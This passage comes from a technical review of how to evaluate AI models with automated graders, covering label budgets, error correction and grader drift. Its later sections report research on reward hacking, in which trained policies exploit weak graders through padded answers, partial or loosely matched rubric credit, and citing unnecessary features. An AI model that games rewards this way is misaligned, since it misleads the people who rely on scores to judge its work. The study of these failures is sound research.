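The factor 1/(1 − *r*²) assumes that the grader gets the best weight. With few labels, a bad estimate of that weight can make PPI++ less accurate than using the expert labels alone.

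In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) estimated how often language models refuse a request. They combined small labeled samples with 1,000 automated verdicts and repeated each test 350 times. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI++ reduced the error by about 30% for some models' answers but raised it by as much as 20% for others.

Eyre and Madras traced the failures to verdicts that hardly vary. The formula for the weight divides by the variance of the verdicts, so a small variance magnifies any error in the numerator. If a grader flags 5% of answers, for example, a random sample of 15 contains no flagged answer 46% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time. The weight then can't be estimated or depends on a single answer. To fix this, they added a constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression, which pulls the weight toward zero. Where PPI++ had done 20% worse than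 the labels alone, this version did about 10% better. The gains were largest at around 20 labels.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out how good the grader has to be. For normally distributed scores and unlimited graded answers, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, is greater than

1/√(*n* − 2).

A grader as good as the one in the example needs only five labels to meet this condition, while one with a correlation of 0.2 needs 28. Real data can require more labels than the formula gives. For a set of protein predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the formula gives four labels, but PPI++ needed about ten.

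PPI++ confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Mani and colleagues prove that a standard way of calculating them always makes them narrower than the interval from the labels alone, even when the PPI++ estimate is less accurate. With 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals on the protein data contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half and then swapping the halves largely fixes this, but it then takes more labels before the grader helps.

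Arawjo's software package, evalstats, doesn't report corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels, and he advises collecting at least 30 for each model or condition. The package stabilizes the weight when labels are scarce. In his simulations with 1,000 graded items, each label was worth about 1.5 labels without the grader, on average, when *r*² was 0.4, and about 2.3 when it was 0.6. In a reanalysis of real student essays with an *r*² of 0.42, 30 labels per group were worth 47.

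Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) used a much higher minimum of 200 expert labels in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, because the corrections became unstable below that. However, they were estimating the five coefficients of a logistic regression, which takes far more data than estimating a single average.

The minimums differ mainly because they apply to different goals. With five labels, a good grader may reduce the typical error of an average, but five are not enough for a trustworthy interval. Arawjo's minimum of 15 is a cautious cutoff for intervals and significance tests, and he describes it as only loosely based on his simulations. For an average pass rate, 30 random labels are a reasonable minimum if the grader is decent and its verdicts vary. With fewer, it is safer to fix the grader's weight in advance from earlier data or to report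 the result from the labels alone.

### Choosing which answers to label

A team can also save labels by choosing more carefully how many to use on each kind of evaluation. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers 1,000 evaluations, 500 each of two kinds. The grader's *r*² is 0.8 on the first kind and 0.3 on the second, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 labels. The design with the fewest labels uses 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second, 94 in all. A design that uses 150 on the first kind and 45 on the second takes 195 labels to reach the same precision.

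That comparison overstates the value of careful allocation, since few teams would concentrate their labels where the grader is already reliable. Simple random sampling would need about 101 labels by Kim's formula. The largest saving over random sampling in Kim's examples was 12.9%, where *r*² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other.

Choosing which answers experts label helps more when wrong answers are rare. A team can sample more of the answers that the grader rejects, though it can't pick equal numbers of right and wrong answers before experts have marked them. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the example grader passes 84% of its answers. About 96% of the passed answers are right, compared with 56% of the rejected ones, so a label on a rejected answer is much harder to predict. The best split of 200 labels is about 133 passed answers and 67 rejected ones. This split estimates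 the model's accuracy as precisely as about 325 random labels would without the grader, whereas 200 random labels with PPI++ match about 264. It also includes about 34 wrong answers, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 200, so it gives a better estimate of the grader's specificity.

With any uneven sample, the team has to weight each group's results by its true share. Here it would multiply the pass rate among the labeled passes by 0.84 and the pass rate among the labeled rejections by 0.16, then add the two.

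If a team keeps checking the result and stops labeling once it looks convincing, ordinary confidence intervals are no longer reliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops, and uses the grader's verdicts to choose which items people label.

### A ranking study with 30 labeled queries

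*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), from Amazon, adapts PPI++ to product search. The metric is the share of the top four results that are relevant, averaged over queries. People judge individual products, so the method first combines the grader's four verdicts into an estimate for the whole query.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a standard error of 4.45 percentage points from 30 labeled queries alone. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labeled queries alone would give.

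The size of this gain is uncertain. The original paper also lists a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with 60,000 graded queries, which would mean no gain, but 3.45 with only 300. More graded queries shouldn't make the estimate less precise, so some of these differences are probably noise. Divekar and Majumder redrew the labeled set 50 times, which is enough to estimate a standard error only to within about 10%.

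Another trial of the method, on a live shopping service, used 100 labeled queries and about 8,400 graded ones. Labeling took two hours. The corrected scores identified the best of three versions of the search system, and a test with real customers confirmed the result. The grader's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and couldn't be used to tell them apart.

### A budget for a chosen margin of error

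Suppose a team wants to know a model's pass rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, and expects it to be near 50%. Using labels alone, it needs

*n*\* = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 385.

With a grader, solving the formula for effective sample size gives the number of labels as

*n* = *n*\*(1 − *r*²)/(1 − *r*²*n*\*/*N*).

With the example grader and 10,000 graded answers, 244 expert labels are enough. At five minutes per label, the grader saves about 12 of 32 hours of expert time. Grading the 10,000 answers would cost about $8 at the lowest commercial price in the Japanese study, assuming one verdict per answer.

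| Margin of error | Labels alone | With the example grader (*r*² = 0.375) | With sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 (*r*² = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 61 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 244 | 142 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 695 | 413 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,650 | 1,022 |

The team doesn't know *r*² at the start, so it might first label 50 random answers. If that sample gave exactly 0.375, a rough 95% interval would still run from 0.16 to 0.58, and the team could need anywhere from about 160 to 325 labels for a five-point margin. It is sensible to plan for a value toward the low end and recalculate as labels come in. The first 50 labels can count toward the total if the team hasn't used them to adjust the grader.

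At Arawjo's lower threshold, an *r*² of 0.2, the grader saves fewer than 80 of the 385 labels, and setting it up and checking it may take more work than it saves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also treats direct checking by people as a serious alternative to measuring a grader's errors. It bases the choice on how well the grader separates right from wrong answers and on the cost of each kind of review.

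The label budget covers one model. Comparing ten models at this precision would take about ten times as many labels, unless the grader makes the same errors on all ten.

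## Whether measured errors hold for other models and later dates

A team that compares ten models could avoid most of the expert labeling by measuring the grader's errors once and using the result for all ten. It could avoid more by reusing the same figures next year. Both plans assume that the grader's errors stay the same across models and over time.

If the grader from the 200-answer example keeps its error rates, it passes 78% of the answers of a new model that is right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the new model is right only 50% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. The grader then passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 75%, of the answers. Correcting these pass rates with the error rates measured on the old labels gives an estimated accuracy of 80% in the first case, which is correct,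 and 75% in the second, which is 25 percentage points too high.

| | 80% right, same error rates | 50% right, lower specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 78% | 75% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% | 75% |
| PPI | 68% | 65% |
| PPI++ (weight 0.61) | 61% | 59% |

Rogan-Gladen requires the grader's error rates to stay the same, and they do for the 80% model. PPI requires the grader's average error to stay the same, but the grader overrated the old answers by ten points and underrates the 80% model by two.

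Both assumptions fail with the lower specificity. The average error rises from 10 points to 25, so PPI is off by the extra 15. Rogan-Gladen divides those 15 points by the old *J* of 0.6 and is off by 25. PPI++ comes closest only because its estimate is pulled toward the old labels' average of 50%, which happens to be right for this model too.

The pass rate alone can't show what has changed. With the old error rates, a model that was right 75% of the time would also have a 75% pass rate.

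Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because a trusted set often has a different share of right answers from the test data. An experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* supports them when the shares differ. It used 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, where people had preferred the first response about half the time, and varied that share in the labeled set. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points throughout. *Causal Judge Evaluation*'s own method, which converts the grader's scores to the reference scale, gave estimates 14 points too low when the labeled share was 30% and 14 points too high when it was 70%. But when the shares matched, its typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

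### Reusing error rates for another model

If a team applies Rogan-Gladen to a new model with error rates measured on an old one, the bias in large samples is

[*θ* × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − *θ*) × (old specificity − new specificity)]/*J*,

where *θ* is the share of the new model's answers that are right and *J* is the old value. A low *J* therefore magnifies any mismatch. In the example above, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.3/0.6, or 25 points.

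Fiedler shows with real answers that a grader's error rates can differ greatly between models. He had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the right answer. He checked their judgments against the exam's answer key. On the biology questions, both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's.

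| Grader | Model graded | Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Gemma 3 was in fact the better model, with 76.6% of its answers right compared with Qwen's 71.8%. Fiedler then corrected Mistral Large's verdicts on both models using the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, as a team would if it had labels only for Qwen. The Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The raw verdicts put it behind by only 13 points, so the correction increased the error, and a team could not have detected this from the interval.

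Most of the error came from the difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed nearly all of Qwen's right answers but only three-quarters of Gemma 3's, and the correction treated the right answers it failed as wrong. The formula predicts an estimate for Gemma 3 about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 24%, which was 52 points too low.

Labeling both models' answers helped, but the comparison was still unreliable. With separate error rates, the Rogan-Gladen interval ran from Gemma 3 being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because Gemma 3's *J* was so close to zero. PPI++, with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 15 points, three times the true lead of 4.8. The true lead was just outside the PPI++ interval of 6 to 24.

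Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them. The biology results would have failed that check, since the differences were 0.29 and 0.35 and both intervals excluded zero. But a team can't rely on *J* alone, because sensitivity and specificity can shift in opposite directions. On the engineering questions, Mistral Large's *J* was 0.34 for Gemma 3 and 0.45 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Its specificity clearly differed, though, at 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 21 points when its true lead was 1.2. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

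A grader may err more on one model's answers even when it doesn't know which model wrote them. One reason is that models produce different kinds of answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labeled records of AI agents using websites. For three graders, sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the records and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest. An agent that succeeds by taking many steps would therefore look far worse than one that succeeds quickly. Length may not be the cause, since long records may also involve harder tasks.

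Ameur and colleagues also ran a partly simulated comparison of four agents. They gave the Rogan-Gladen correction the exact average error rates, so the remaining bias came from differences between the agents. That bias reached 24.5 points, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. With a random sample of expert labels and an estimator similar to PPI++, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

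Running the grader several times and taking the majority verdict isn't a reliable remedy, because it makes the grader more consistent, including in its errors. If a grader catches a certain kind of mistake 40% of the time, a majority of three independent runs catches it only 35% of the time.

### The transport test

*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a way to check whether old labels suit a new model. A team first fits a conversion from the grader's scores to the experts' scores on one model's answers, for example by isotonic regression. It then has experts label a small sample of the next model's answers and calculates a residual for each:

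residual = expert's score − converted grader score.

The mean residual over all the next model's answers equals the gap between that model's true average and the average the team would report. If the mean residual in the sample of those answers differs significantly from zero, the team should refit the conversion or decline to report a score. The paper calls this a transport test.

The paper tested the conversion on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano grading the responses. The conversion was fitted to responses from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested on four other setups: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a new system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. The first three passed. The unhelpful model failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the converted scores would have overrated it by 0.31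 on average.

An unhelpful model is easy to catch because its answers are unlike anything the conversion was fitted to. A more realistic failure occurred on programming problems, where unit tests supplied the correct verdicts. When GPT-4o mini graded its own solutions, it overrated them by an average of 6.5 points (mean residual −0.065).

The reference scores for the Arena responses in this test came from GPT-5, not from people. GPT-5 was about 16 times as expensive as the grader, GPT-4.1 nano. The three passes are evidence that the grader's scores still predicted GPT-5's, but the test would miss a bias that the two OpenAI models share, because such a bias would leave the residuals at zero. Checking whether the grader's scores still predict experts' judgments requires expert labels.

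Passing the test also means less when the sample is small. In the 200-answer example, the conversion counts an answer the grader passes as 0.75 and one it rejects as 0.125. If the grader's specificity falls to 0.4, the converted average is 59% and the mean residual is −9 points. The paper recommends 50 to 200 labels per model. If we treat the conversion as exact, a standard test would detect this shift about 28% of the time with 50 labels, 50% with 100, and 79% with 200.

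The test can also fail when the grader's error rates haven't changed. For the model that is right 80% of the time, the converted average is 61%, so the mean residual is +19 points. The conversion is wrong for this model, even though Rogan-Gladen with the same old labels would be exact. A team should use the fresh labels to recalculate sensitivity and specificity before concluding that the grader's error rates have changed.

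A mean residual of zero can result from large errors that cancel. If the converted scores are 20 points too high for long answers and 20 points too low for short ones, a model that writes equal numbers of each will pass the test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* acknowledges this limit and suggests checking residuals within subgroups and within each tenth of the score range. Each check uses only a fraction of the labels, so it can detect only larger errors.

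### Attempts to do without new labels

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can be guaranteed to adapt old labels to new answers that experts have not marked, though doing so would be cheaper than having experts mark them. For example, two sets of new answers could look identical to the grader and get identical scores, even though 25% of the answers are right in one set and 75% in the other. A method that uses only the answers and scores must give the same estimate of the percentage right for both sets, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

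They then tested 13 graders that report how likely an answer is to be correct, using eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarizing, and 1,176 transfers from one task to another. In the main group of 448 transfers, they fitted Platt scaling to 24 answers from one task and applied it to another. This made the probabilities less accurate than the grader's raw ones in 34% of transfers. Fitting it to 16 labeled answers from the new task instead lowered that share to 12%.

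Reweighting the old answers to resemble the new ones, a standard statistical remedy, did no better than using them unweighted. A simple classifier could identify almost perfectly which task a question came from, so hardly any old answers resembled the new ones. In a simulation where the two groups overlapped, reweighting worked well.

Afrin and Shihab also checked a common warning sign, a difference in the share of right answers between the old and new sets. Its correlation with the harm done by the old conversion was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Their samples were small, with 40 questions per task, and the labels came mostly from fixed rules instead of experts. Moving from mathematics to summaries is also a bigger change than moving from one version of a model to the next. Still, 16 relevant labels helped more than 24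 from elsewhere.

### When the grader itself changes

Graders also change, because providers update commercial models, sometimes without notice, and developers edit grading prompts. If the average score of a chatbot's answers then drops, the team doesn't know whether the chatbot or the grader caused the drop.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labeled answers that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels must come from the grader.

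A team will want to check this gap continually, which ordinary significance tests don't allow. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and over hundreds of checks one becomes likely. Li uses a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each rescored anchor, multiplies the stake by

1 + *λ*(*g*₀ − *g*),

where *g* is the gap between the grader's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *g*₀ is its average at the start, and *λ* is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the new score. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem by Ville from 1939 then says that the chance of its ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the team looks.

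If the grader becomes harsher by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.1, and with *λ* = 1 each anchor multiplies the stake by about 1.1. Without noise, the stake would pass 100 after 49 anchors. For each quality the grader rates, Li places one bet that scores have become harsher and one that they have become more lenient. Five qualities require ten bets, so raising an alarm when any stake reaches 100 limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%.

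Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each run had 1,200 items, and the grader rescored one of 200 anchors at every fifth item. Any change to the grader came after the first 300 items. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by at most 0.07. The other was an instruction to the original model to grade more strictly, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. The table gives results for chatbot answers first and summaries second, from 60 runs each.

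| Test on the anchors | False alarms without a change | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Ordinary test, repeated at every step | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The detection rates appear to exclude runs where the alarm came before the change, which would explain why Li elsewhere counts 60 of 60 detections for the new model on chatbot answers. Detection was slow for small changes. The median delay for the new model was about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors. The test detected the new model in only 7% of runs with 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items.

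A team also needs to avoid mistaking a change in the grader for a decline in the chatbot. A stricter grader lowers the scores of new answers too, so the chatbot alarm can go off before the anchor alarm. Li's rule is therefore to attribute the change to the grader if the anchor alarm goes off first or within a set number of items after the chatbot alarm. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the stricter prompt as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the chatbot, which the team would address under the rule only after dealing with the grader. The new model was a less demanding test of this rule, because its scores mostly went up and the chatbot alarm reacts only to drops.

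Anchors can't reveal every change that matters. Li's test pools all topics, so it could be slow to detect a change in the grader that affected only, say, programming answers. It also relies on the human labels still being correct, and they may become wrong as standards change. If the policy starts making new kinds of mistakes that the grader misses, old anchors won't reveal them.

### Comparing trusted answers with training answers

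When a grader supplies rewards, the policy's answers can change with every update, and training may actively favor answers that the grader wrongly passes. A team can check in stages whether its trusted set still applies, starting with comparisons that need no expert time:

1. Record the topic, length and grader's score of every trusted answer, and which model wrote it at what stage of training. Do the same for a large random sample of the policy's current answers. Rescore the trusted answers with the current grader.
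2. Sort both sets into a few broad groups, such as short and long answers on each main topic. Note any group that is common in training but has few trusted answers, or only right ones.
3. Where there are enough trusted answers, estimate the grader's error rates within each group. Correct each group's pass rate separately, then average the results according to the groups' shares in training.
4. Have experts label a fresh random sample of the policy's current answers, using the original instructions and without seeing the grader's verdicts.
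5. Compare sensitivity, specificity and the mean error on the fresh sample with the values expected from the old labels. If they clearly differ, stop using the old labels to correct current scores.

A change in the mix of answers can explain some apparent changes in the grader. Suppose the grader's specificity is 0.8 on short answers and 0.4 on long ones, and three-quarters of the wrong answers in the trusted set are short. Overall specificity is then 0.7. If the policy later writes longer answers and three-quarters of the wrong ones are long, overall specificity falls to 0.5, even though specificity on each kind of answer is unchanged. For this reason, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately.

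Matching on more features quickly makes the groups too small. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups based on length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five right and five wrong labeled answers in each. With 600 labels, the qualifying groups covered only 21% of the new agents' work. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Having experts label a random 12% of the new work reduced the average error to about 2 points.

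Matching on the grader's score has a different weakness. Two answers with the same score may not be equally likely to be right, and the team is trying to detect changes in how scores relate to correctness. In the 200-answer example, 75% of the passed answers were right, but only 60% are right after specificity falls to 0.4. Comparing scores can still show that the policy now gets high scores that hardly any trusted answer received, in which case the old labels provide little evidence about the policy's high-scoring answers.

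The fresh sample has to be random because the team can't know in advance which feature matters. Random selection gives an unbiased estimate even if the groups were badly chosen.

Checking old labels may take as many fresh labels as replacing them. To show that the conversion in the 200-answer example is still accurate to within five points, a team would need about 240 fresh labels, even if the observed mean residual were zero. With PPI++ and plenty of graded answers, the team could use about the same number of fresh labels to estimate the policy's true pass rate to within five points, without any old labels. Reusing old labels saves money mainly when a team can accept a looser check, or when one check covers several models that write similar answers.

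In a training run, the team has to sample again at several checkpoints, and it shouldn't pool the results as though they came from one model. The intervals that Ameur and colleagues propose for repeated inspection, for example, are valid only while the agent stays the same. If the team samples at the start, middle and end of a 100-step run, and experts can label only 200 answers in all, each checkpoint gets about 67. That is enough to notice specificity falling from 0.7 to 0.4 but not from 0.7 to 0.6.

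## Experiments that train a model against an imperfect grader

During training, the grader's mistakes affect which answers become more common. Suppose the grader from the 200-answer example rejects 80% of plain wrong answers but only 20% of wrong answers padded with impressive detail. If one wrong answer in six is padded, the grader's specificity is 0.7, as before. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the grader passes it.

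| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Specificity | Grader's pass rate | Rogan-Gladen with the original error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.53 | 79% | 82% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.34 | 86% | 94% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.24 | 88% | 97% |

The policy improves because right answers pass most often. But plain mistakes disappear faster than padded ones, so after three rounds 93% of the remaining wrong answers are padded. Specificity falls by two-thirds, even though the grader treats each kind of answer the same way it did at the start. If padded wrong answers passed more often than right ones, accuracy would eventually fall while the pass rate kept rising.

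Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of decline in policies optimized against reward models. Tracking it with people would have required too many human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. As the policy optimized another reward model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise as proportional to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. It also notes that the 2022 study found no clear law for the amount of preference data, so a team can't use those results to estimate how many labels would postpone the decline.

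### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the divergence criterion by criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rubric scores as rewards. In each domain, they ran the same training once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On the model's answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

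The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders' verdicts with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each domain.

| Grader | Macro-F1 with medical experts | Macro-F1 with science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| Individual panel members | 0.797–0.809 | 0.794–0.813 |
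| Panel, when all three reject | 0.805 | 0.803 |

The panel matched the experts better than the weak grader did, but only about as well as the strong grader. So when the panel and the strong grader disagree, the panel may be wrong. The answers the experts marked came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so this check doesn't cover answers from a policy trained against a grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate* to measure how much of the policy's progress was false. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader marked as met but had not at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

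Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rate of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the reward was false, since it covers only new credits. It can also rise because real improvements run out while false credits keep arriving at the same pace. But other scores confirm that the weak grader's policy got worse late in training. The panel's score for its medical answers peaked at about 0.38 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. HealthBench, again with GPT-4.1 as grader, also recorded a decline:

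| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Even with the weak grader, the policy finished well above its starting point. Stopping at step 200 would have kept most of the benefit, but a team would have had no reason to stop there based on the training reward.

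Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and sorted them into three kinds:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, such as recommending a test and explaining why, and the grader accepts an answer that covers only some of them.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The answer never states the required claim, but the grader infers it from the context.
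- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses the right topic or a related concept without making the specific claim.

The weak grader produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, split among the categories in nearly the same proportions. Language models did the sorting, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The categories can still help experts write near-misses for a trusted set.

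Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The two probabilities converged while training was working. Under the weak grader, the convergence stalled or reversed within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This measure can help a team decide when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric is good.

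### Strong grading of an incomplete rubric

The medical policy trained with the strong grader wrote answers that scored well on the rubric but seemed worse overall. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel's average rating rose from 4.6 to 5.6 for completeness, but fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual correctness, from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness and from 4.9 to 3.9 for overall quality.

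About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation and did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the changes.

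No physician compared the answers. The instructions for judging without a rubric also favored the shorter ones, because they told the models to mark a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it makes the size of the reversal depend partly on the prompt. On HealthBench's questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Still, however well a grader applies a rubric, it cannot penalize a fault that the rubric omits.

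### Training when the true reward is known

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task that a program can grade exactly. The model being trained explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a program can try them all and find every smallest set of features that determines the decision.

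The true reward is mainly the F1 score of the features the explanation cites. F1 combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation includes. An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.375/(0.375 + 1), or about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven flawed graders and measured the *selection error* of each, which is how often the grader prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half. A grader that chooses at random has a selection error of 0.5. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each grader for 150 steps. The policy started with a true score of 0.731. Two values in the last column are from two runs.

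| Grader | Selection error | Average error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
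| Confuses related features | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

The grader that checked only sufficiency rewarded citing unnecessary features, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In one run, its final score was 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy cited more and more features, but its explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The grader that checked only the decision passed nearly every answer. Group relative policy optimization learns from differences in score between answers, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update.

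### What the audit predicted

Three measurements predicted which kind of failure each grader would cause: selection error, the direction of the average error, and how often all answers got the same score in a short pilot. The language-model grader was a good test because it had overrated the policy's first answers, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit found few ranking errors and a slight tendency to be strict. The policy ended about level with those trained on the exact reward, though this was a single run.

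They also fitted a formula for damage, the true score that a policy loses compared with exact-reward training:

damage ≈ *β* × selection error × share of steps that produce an update.

The fitted *β* was 1.81 for graders that were too lenient on average and 0.77 for those that were too strict. This difference depends heavily on the formula's last factor. The sufficiency grader and the 15% noise grader had similar selection errors and did similar damage, about 0.2 each. The formula makes the sufficiency grader look worse because only about 60% of its steps produced an update. The audit behind the formula came after these training runs, so only the replications could test the formula's predictions.

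The replications used different software, models and numerical precision. The sufficiency grader overrated the policy trained against it in every configuration and made that policy worse in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. This time, lenient errors were clearly more harmful than random ones. In two matched pairs of runs, training against the sufficiency grader lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while training with 15% noise lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012.

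The amount of damage did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten new ones, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the gap. A further test on 14 real security policies was inconclusive because the task was too easy to train on. The audit is therefore better at identifying a dangerous grader than at predicting how much damage training against it will do.

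It worked partly because its test explanations included faults that the policy had not yet learned, such as citing every feature. A random sample of an untrained policy's answers might contain few such faults. Experts could add them to a trusted set by taking good answers and padding them or deleting a required claim.

### Cheap graders that trained good policies

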